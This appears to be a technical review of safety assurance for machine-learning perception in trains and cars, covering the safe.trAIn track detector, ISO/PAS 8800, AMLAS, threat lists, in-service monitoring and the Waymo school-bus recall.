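One annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track structure, so the guidelines must first define "track". To find out how much label errors matter, developers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels they have deliberately degraded. They test both versions on separate images with accurate labels:

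|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε

PI is the performance indicator, here the average IoU, and F_acc and F_inacc are the two trained versions. The result covers only the kind of error that the developers introduced. For example, if they shift the edges of the labels at random, they learn nothing about the effect of annotators always stopping their track markings at 200 metres.

The requirement to review x% of the labels sets how much checking a team must do but doesn't limit how many labels can be wrong. If x is 20, a team that reviews 20% of its labels passes however many mistakes it finds. Adding a limit would help, for example that a random sample of 300 labels must contain no serious mistakes. A sample that met this limit would show with 95% confidence that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1%.

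The third label requirement allows developers to delete suspicious images instead of correcting them. Images of snow-covered track are hard to label, and the software may well flag them as suspicious, so deletion could remove the examples the detector needs most.

### Requirements for synthetic images

Railway accidents are rare, so developers need synthetic images of them. Schnitzer compares real and synthetic images in two ways:

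|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε₁

Δ(P_real, P_synth) ≤ ε₂

The first formula compares the model's scores on the two datasets. In the second, P_real and P_synth are the distributions of the network's internal values for real and synthetic images, and Δ is the distance between them. Schnitzer adds this check because similar scores could depend heavily on which images the developers compared. A network might score equally well on both datasets while relying on an unnaturally sharp edge between gravel and grass in the synthetic images.

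The two datasets must also match in other respects, such as the share of rainy scenes. Otherwise the developers may be measuring the effect of rain.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the safe.trAIn project could not show that the gap between real and synthetic data was harmless. They knew of no publication that had shown this.

### Requirements for robustness

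Schnitzer derives six kinds of disturbance from the ODD: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track and geometric changes to the image. The detector must satisfy

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

Each condition has its own threshold, which should reflect how likely and how severe the condition is.

Real images of these conditions are scarce, so the developers alter ordinary ones, for instance by lowering the brightness. The robustness tests therefore depend on how realistic the artificial images are, which is the concern the project could not resolve.

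Nobody can be sure that the list of six kinds of disturbance is complete, so Schnitzer also requires a search for unknown conditions that make the detector fail, which the paper calls a counterfactual analysis.

### One requirement passes and another fails

Schnitzer sets no thresholds, so all the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the detector's average IoU on real and synthetic images may differ by at most 0.03. The average is 0.91 on 2,000 real images and 0.93 on 2,000 synthetic ones, with each image from a different scene. If the IoU of single images has a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.014 to 0.026, so the detector meets the requirement.

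With only 100 images of each kind, the same averages would give an interval from about −0.01 to 0.05. This would still pass under the formula, although the true difference could easily exceed 0.03. Schnitzer asks for enough data to give statistically significant results, but the formula contains no confidence level.

Suppose the detector must reach an IoU of 0.85 under each of the six kinds of disturbance. It scores 0.90 under five of them and 0.78 with droplets on the lens. Its average is 0.88, but it fails the requirement. The developers could add images with droplets to the training data and retrain the detector, or fit a device that keeps the lens clean. Retraining produces a new model, so they would have to repeat the synthetic data test that the old one passed.

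It is hard to say whether 0.85 is the right threshold, because the method does not connect IoU with the target of missing at most 1% of obstacles. Schnitzer leaves the choice to a team of experts. A more direct approach would be to simulate the complete system with increasingly inaccurate masks and find the point at which it misses more than 1% of obstacles.

### The exclusion of adversarial attacks

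Schnitzer excludes both small changes to pixels and misleading patterns placed in the scene because the system's risk analysis rated the likelihood that someone would craft such inputs as negligible. Schnitzer's other reason is that academics still question the benefit of testing a model against these inputs and hardening it.

The first reason is somewhat convincing, because anyone who wants to derail a train can put a heavy object on the rails, which takes less skill than misleading a neural network. The track also does not move, so the system can compare the detector's mask with a map. Schnitzer does not mention the map in this argument, although it may be the best reason to worry less about the detector.

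But a risk analysis cannot estimate the likelihood of sabotage from past frequencies when no such train is in service. It should also consider people who only want to stop a train. Someone might think it a prank to put up a pattern that makes the detector report track where there is none, which might cause emergency braking. Excluding sabotage also removes a reason to test for accidents, since a poster showing a railway line could mislead the detector even if nobody intended it to.

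The second reason is weak. Schnitzer's only source for it is Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced strong attacks that defeated a prominent defence. That result is a reason to distrust weak tests, but it doesn't justify abandoning testing. The project's partners also differed on this point. Meller and colleagues, writing for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, list robustness against attacks as a requirement for AI systems in railways.

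The exclusion seems defensible for the track detector, but only if the map provides an independent check. It would not be defensible for the detector for people, because no map shows where people are. As written, the requirement is only for an argument that experts approve, so an unsupported claim of "unlikely" could satisfy it. A test would make the requirement stronger, for example that the train must either follow the map or brake whenever someone feeds a false mask into the system.

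### What the project could not demonstrate

The case study covers one component and three of the project's 22 concerns, and it reports no measurements. Schnitzer does not claim that the chosen metrics are sufficient, and states that the method does not estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. Breaking a concern into goals can also leave out part of it. For example, a goal about average IoU leaves out distant track.

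Zeller and Schnitzer found suitable methods for most of the other concerns on the list, but the project could not show that it had dealt with four of them: synthetic data, rare "corner cases", the model's uncertainty, and data that drift over time.

Independent inspection bodies took part in the project and assessed its trial safety case. The railway software standard EN 50716 recommends against AI at every safety integrity level from 1 to 4, so a team that uses it anyway has to justify this for its own application. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, gives the verdict of TÜV Rheinland, one of these bodies:

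- The system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use.
- The choice of thresholds was not convincing, nor was the evidence that the tests were representative.
- Nobody had examined whether the software tools used in development were fit for the purpose.
- The basic method was promising, but the project needed to apply it more fully and precisely.

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. The project aimed for a prototype and the outline of a safety case, not a finished product, which makes these results less damning.

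The partners disagree about how widely others can use the results. In *Safe.trAIn*, the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, which led the work on the safety case, calls the concepts and tools a transferable basis for other industries. Röhrig writes that nobody can yet simply transfer or generalise the procedure. Other projects can easily reuse the four steps, but not the evidence or the thresholds, which take most of the work to produce.

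### Changing one fact at a time

In the base case, the developers train the detector from scratch on their own images and freeze it before service, and fences keep the public away from the line. The table shows what else changes if one of these conditions changes.

| Change | Effect on the threat list | Properties that need new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pre-trained model | Adds backdoors and inherited defects | Integrity, traceability, auditability, independence |
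| Public access to the trackside | Restores adversarial inputs; adds unfamiliar scenes | Local robustness, representative data, resilience |
| Retraining on fleet data | Adds poisoning at each update, loss of earlier abilities and concept drift | Integrity, repeatability, maintainability |
| Operation only in a closed depot | Removes high speed; adds parallel tracks and frequent obstacles | Complete specification, representative data |

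If the developers start from a bought model, they can check their own labels but not the supplier's, so the first labelling goal no longer covers everything the model has learned. The supplier may also have trained on public railway images that the developers use for testing, which would inflate the test scores. If the detector for people starts from the same weights, the two detectors may fail together. An attacker who buys the same model can use it to prepare attacks, which weakens the argument for excluding attacks. A new requirement could be that the supplier identifies every training dataset and that none overlaps with the test data.

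If the public can reach the line by a footpath or level crossing, anyone can put a pattern in front of the camera without climbing a fence, so the team has to reconsider the excluded goal. Level crossings also change the ordinary scenes. The road surface hides everything but the tops of the rails, so the labelling guidelines must state what counts as track there. To guard against attacks, the team could require that no printed object of up to one square metre beside the line shifts the track position used for braking by more than half a metre. That limit is illustrative, and checking the detected track against the map might be the easiest way to meet it.

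The development pipeline in Zeller's talk stores examples on which the model did badly and reloads them later. If trains in service supply such examples, someone has to decide which predictions were bad. A pipeline that looks for disagreement between the camera and the laser scanner will never collect scenes in which both make the same mistake.

Outsiders can also influence what the pipeline collects. If 30 trains a day pass a poster that misleads the detector, and each stores ten images of it, the dataset gains 9,000 images in a month. These images would be useful for training if their labels were correct, but training on labels produced by the model could reinforce its mistake.

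Retraining also brings back concept drift, a threat that Zeller and Schnitzer dropped because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is a good reason for a frozen detector of people, but if a later version of the labelling guidelines defines track as the whole structure instead of just the rails, the right answer for the same image changes. The team should therefore relabel old images whenever the definition changes.

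**A closed depot.** Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German programme for digital railways, is developing something close to this variant, with driverless trips to and from sidings, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed, a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared stops within about 90 metres, so the detector no longer has to recognise track half a kilometre away. Closing the depot also largely removes public access as a threat, although employees could still interfere.

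However, the safety target may have to be stricter in a depot. If a regional train meets one dangerous obstacle a year, a detector that misses 1% of them will miss about one every 100 years. If a depot train meets a worker or a parked wagon on its track once a day, the same miss rate means a miss about every 100 days. Collisions at lower speed are less severe, but they can still kill a worker. The depot also has many parallel tracks and points, so a mask that marks every track correctly may not show which one the train will take.

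### A traffic sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The British standards body BSI has published an example that does contain thresholds, for a traffic sign detector in an automated car (Hawkins, 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). While Schnitzer starts from known weaknesses of AI, Hawkins starts from the vehicle and asks how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. The detector must then find stop signs in 95% of frames when they are within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.

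Hawkins translates these safety requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that accounts for missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. The detector must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. In a test with artificial haze, the chosen model stayed above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

Schnitzer's case study lacks this chain from the vehicle to the model. But even with the chain, a model judged by a combined score can pass without meeting the original requirements. A detector that misses 8% of stop signs, raises no false alarms and places every box correctly would score about 0.92. It would pass the 0.90 threshold but fail the requirement to find signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins does say that developers must justify the threshold against the original requirements.

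Schnitzer's list of concerns would in turn expose gaps in the traffic sign example. The roughly 52,000 images come from Germany, while the car is meant for British roads. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, but removing signs doesn't add the British ones missing from the German data. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones and check a random sample of them, but they don't require anyone to compare the model's performance on real and synthetic rain. They also start from a network built for an automated truck, because they consider the driving scenes similar, and set no requirement on where its weights came from.

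Hawkins does not address deliberate attacks either. The requirement on damaged signs would cover ordinary vandalism, but not stickers designed to make the detector misclassify one sign as another.

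## Checking the threat list and keeping it current

An assessor has to judge a threat list without having built the system, so it helps to start from documents written for other purposes, such as purchase records and the software's version history. The four checks below start with whether the list covers the whole current system, because evidence about an older system is of little use.

### Activities and assets

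The team should have examined every development activity and every asset, even those for which it found no threat. The assessor can check this by working backwards from the product and tracing a training image, a software library and the installed weights to activities in the team's record. If 4,000 night images came from a supplier who appears in the invoices but not in the record, the team has not considered how that supplier's work could go wrong.

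Gaps also show in the list itself. An activity may have no entries and no explanation of why, or a single row for "training" may cover a dozen scripts. Rare activities, such as relabelling old images or disposing of old models, are easy to forget.

### Reasons for striking out threats

Each reason for striking out a threat must still be true. For example, a team may have struck out poisoned field data because "the model is frozen", but the release notes show three new versions in a year. The assessor should compare the date of the system description with the dates of the latest changes to the design, the suppliers and the ODD. If the description is older than any of these changes, the team has to confirm every reason that depends on it.

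Somebody must also be able to notice when a reason for excluding a threat stops being true. If the team excluded attacks on a train's track detector because fences keep the public away, whoever inspects the fences has to tell the team about any gap.

### From threat to evidence

The assessor traces each remaining threat to a property, a requirement and a piece of evidence. The most obvious failure is a requirement with no threshold. Other failures include evidence from a test of an earlier model version and a single test report cited for ten unrelated threats. A threshold of 0.87 next to a score of 0.871 is suspicious if the document history shows that someone entered the threshold after the test.

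Checking a random sample of entries will probably reveal widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss an isolated gap. If 6 of 60 entries lack valid evidence, an assessor who checks 15 at random has an 84% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one entry is defective, the chance is 25%, so the assessor should check the entry for every threat that could kill someone.

### One list for safety and security

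Safety and security teams can keep separate working documents, but they need the same set of threats and the same system description. An assessor can test this by asking each team separately who deals with a dishonest annotator. If each team names the other, nobody is dealing with that threat. It is also a bad sign if the security team has closed an entry because its controls should keep intruders out, since the safety team still needs to know what the car does if an intruder gets in.

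In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA similarly says that the themes of its framework are most useful "when they are considered together, rather than as separate checklists".

### AMLAS and the assurance case

An assurance case connects the threat list, the requirements and the evidence in one argument. At the University of York, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues developed a six-stage method for building one, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which they describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). The table applies the six stages to the threat that fog hides a stop sign from a traffic sign detector, the example Hawkins used for ISO/PAS 8800.

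| Stage | What the team does | For fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assigns safety requirements to the component | The detector must find stop signs early enough for the car to stop |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into performance and robustness | The detector must reach its required score at all four fog levels |
| 3. Data | Checks relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness | Images exist for each level |
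| 4. Learning | Builds and selects a model, and logs the reasons | The log explains how the choice affects results in fog |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently of its developers | Testers combine fog with low light and partly hidden signs |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the integrated component and plans its monitoring | The team records how much fog it expects, and watches for more |

For each stage, AMLAS provides a diagram with a claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The team fills in the blanks for its own system. The diagram also shows assumptions, which makes them easier to challenge. One assumption in the stage 1 diagram is that the safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. If the hazard analysis overlooked something, the top claim can be false even though all the evidence is sound.

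A claim that looks simple can require a lot of data. Paterson and colleagues suggest four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, and they require samples for every viable one. An assessor can ask how many samples each combination has, and why any combination has none.

Verification data should come from people with an "adversarial mindset", and should contain more than the usual share of difficult cases. This helps find weaknesses, but it makes the test score a poor estimate of the failure rate in use. A team that needs that rate for a failure budget should keep a second, representative test set.

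AMLAS has no separate stage for attacks, so a team has to add listed threats such as poisoning to the data and verification arguments itself. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise safety metrics for ML and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that the evidence takes much work to produce, and that the process is mostly manual and does not fully cover systems that learn in service.

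### Recording doubt about the evidence

A diagram that shows evidence for every claim can look equally convincing whether the evidence is strong or weak. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses this by adding "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. Chen and colleagues explain that the team must either answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk.

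Suppose a team claims that fewer than 1% of its pedestrian labels contain a serious mistake, because reviewers found none in a random sample of 300. The record of doubts might look like this:

| Doubt | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The sample contained only daytime images | Answered | Reviewers found no serious mistakes in 300 night images either |
| The reviewers followed the same vague instructions as the annotators | Open | The comparison with laser scans is unfinished |
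| Reviewers cannot check labels for people over 150 metres away | Accepted | At its permitted speed, the car can stop well within that distance |

Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, record doubt in both words and numbers and study how it spreads through the argument. Numbers can expose excessive confidence. If an argument needs five claims and an expert is 95% sure of each, the expert should be only 77% sure that all five are true, assuming the doubts are independent. With 20 such claims the figure falls to 36%. But the inputs are still judgements, however precise the result. The words are more useful to an assessor than the numbers because a note such as "same vague instructions" suggests what to check next.

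### Confirmation bias and missing threats

Critics object that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Chen and colleagues note that teams sometimes draw up the argument to document decisions they have already made. They also list confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved in practice. Threat lists carry the same risk, since a team can stop looking for threats once every row is full.

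A related objection is that no list or argument can show that it is complete. Chen and colleagues try to address this with a grid that divides a self-driving car's development into phases and considers six factors in each: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Possible omissions show up as empty cells, but a cell that has an entry may still be missing others.

The team can answer these critics by searching for counter-evidence. It can give testers a fixed time to make the system fail and reward them if they succeed. It should also record unsuccessful attempts and how long they lasted, because finding nothing in two months is stronger evidence than finding nothing in two hours.

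Independent review helps too, and it can give a rough estimate of how many threats are missing. Suppose one team finds 40 threats and another, working separately, finds 30, including 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If the second team's 30 threats are also 60% of all threats, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

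Operating limits reduce the harm from threats that both teams missed. A carmaker can begin with low speeds and good weather, then extend the ODD as evidence accumulates. It can also tighten the limits. After finding that its driverless cars might drive into standing water, Waymo restricted operation in bad weather while it developed a permanent fix, as NHTSA recorded in 2026.

The critics are right that none of this proves the threat list is complete, so work on it has to continue after approval. Without a list, however, an assessor could not see which threats the team had considered.

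### What to record in service

Two objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper cover this work. SA-02 requires the applicant to identify which data to record in service. The data should show whether performance is worsening and whether design assumptions still hold, especially those about the ODD. SA-03 requires the applicant to choose metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, so that a failing assumption triggers an investigation. EASA wants the data to include near misses and to be detailed enough to find root causes. It also suggests repeating the original safety assessment with data from service.

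The pedestrian detector in the earlier fog example kept its total error below 1% only while fog made up less than about 5.3% of the images. Under SA-02, its maker might record visibility along with a sample of images. Under SA-03, the maker might expect fog in 2% of images and investigate if the share exceeds 4% in any month. At 4%, the error would be 0.88%, which leaves some time to act before the error reaches 1%.

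Thresholds for rare events have to allow for chance. If the safety assessment predicts two near misses a quarter, a threshold of six would cause a false alarm about once every 15 years, but it would have a 45% chance of missing a threefold increase in any one quarter. A threshold of five would lower that chance to 29% but cause a false alarm about once every five years. The counts also need an independent source, such as radar tracks or operators' reports, since a detector cannot log the people it fails to detect.

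Thresholds cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has thought to measure. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. A new hazard emerged during deployment, when the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. This led to a reassessment of the original hazard analysis.

Security needs its own review dates, because an attack can become practical without any change in the recorded data. EASA warns that the protection of an ML application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, so a review interval copied from conventional equipment may be too long.

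### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car then drove on while the bus was still signalling.

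The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the change. Waymo did not say whether the new prediction method was a learned model, but retraining a model could have the same effect on software that uses its output.

Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week, so the cars drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks, or 1.3 million per citation. Ordinary test drives could easily miss such a fault. Staged encounters with school buses might have revealed it if testers had thought to test the two functions together.

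The incidents continued after the update. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more that November, although Waymo believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while children were boarding. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not give a probable cause.

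In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the known violations had occurred after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) counts 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence of a fix, since the first known case in 2025 did not lead to a citation.

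In the January incident, a person's wrong answer led to the same hazard by a different route. A team that had marked the hazard as closed after correcting the software would have missed this. After an incident, the team should recheck every path to the hazard, including paths that involve people who can override or advise the system.

### Events that should reopen the list

| Event | What to check again |
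|---|---|
| New data source | Labelling, provenance, poisoning, overlap with the test data |
| Retraining | All requirements the old model met, and every component that uses the model's output |
| Changed ODD | Coverage of the data, error limits for each condition, the safe response |
| Newly published attack | Reasons for striking out attacks, and tests of existing defences |
| Incident or near miss | Every path to the same hazard, and similar functions elsewhere |
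| Change to a supplier, another component or an operator's role | Reasons and assumptions that depend on the old arrangement |

Retraining is easiest to control when each new version is a separate release that someone has to approve. EASA's 2025 rule proposal would preserve this control in aviation by ruling out continuous learning in safety-related systems, Halldale reports. Owners who rely on someone else's model may have less control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers of large language models can change them without notice. A contract can require notice, and the owner can check for changes by running the same inputs every day and comparing the model's answers.

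Too many new attacks are published for a security engineer to review each one in detail, but the engineer can discard most of them by asking whether the attack works on the system's kind of sensor and task, and whether anyone could get the access it requires. If both answers are yes, the team should reopen the entry, even if it has already crossed the threat off the list.
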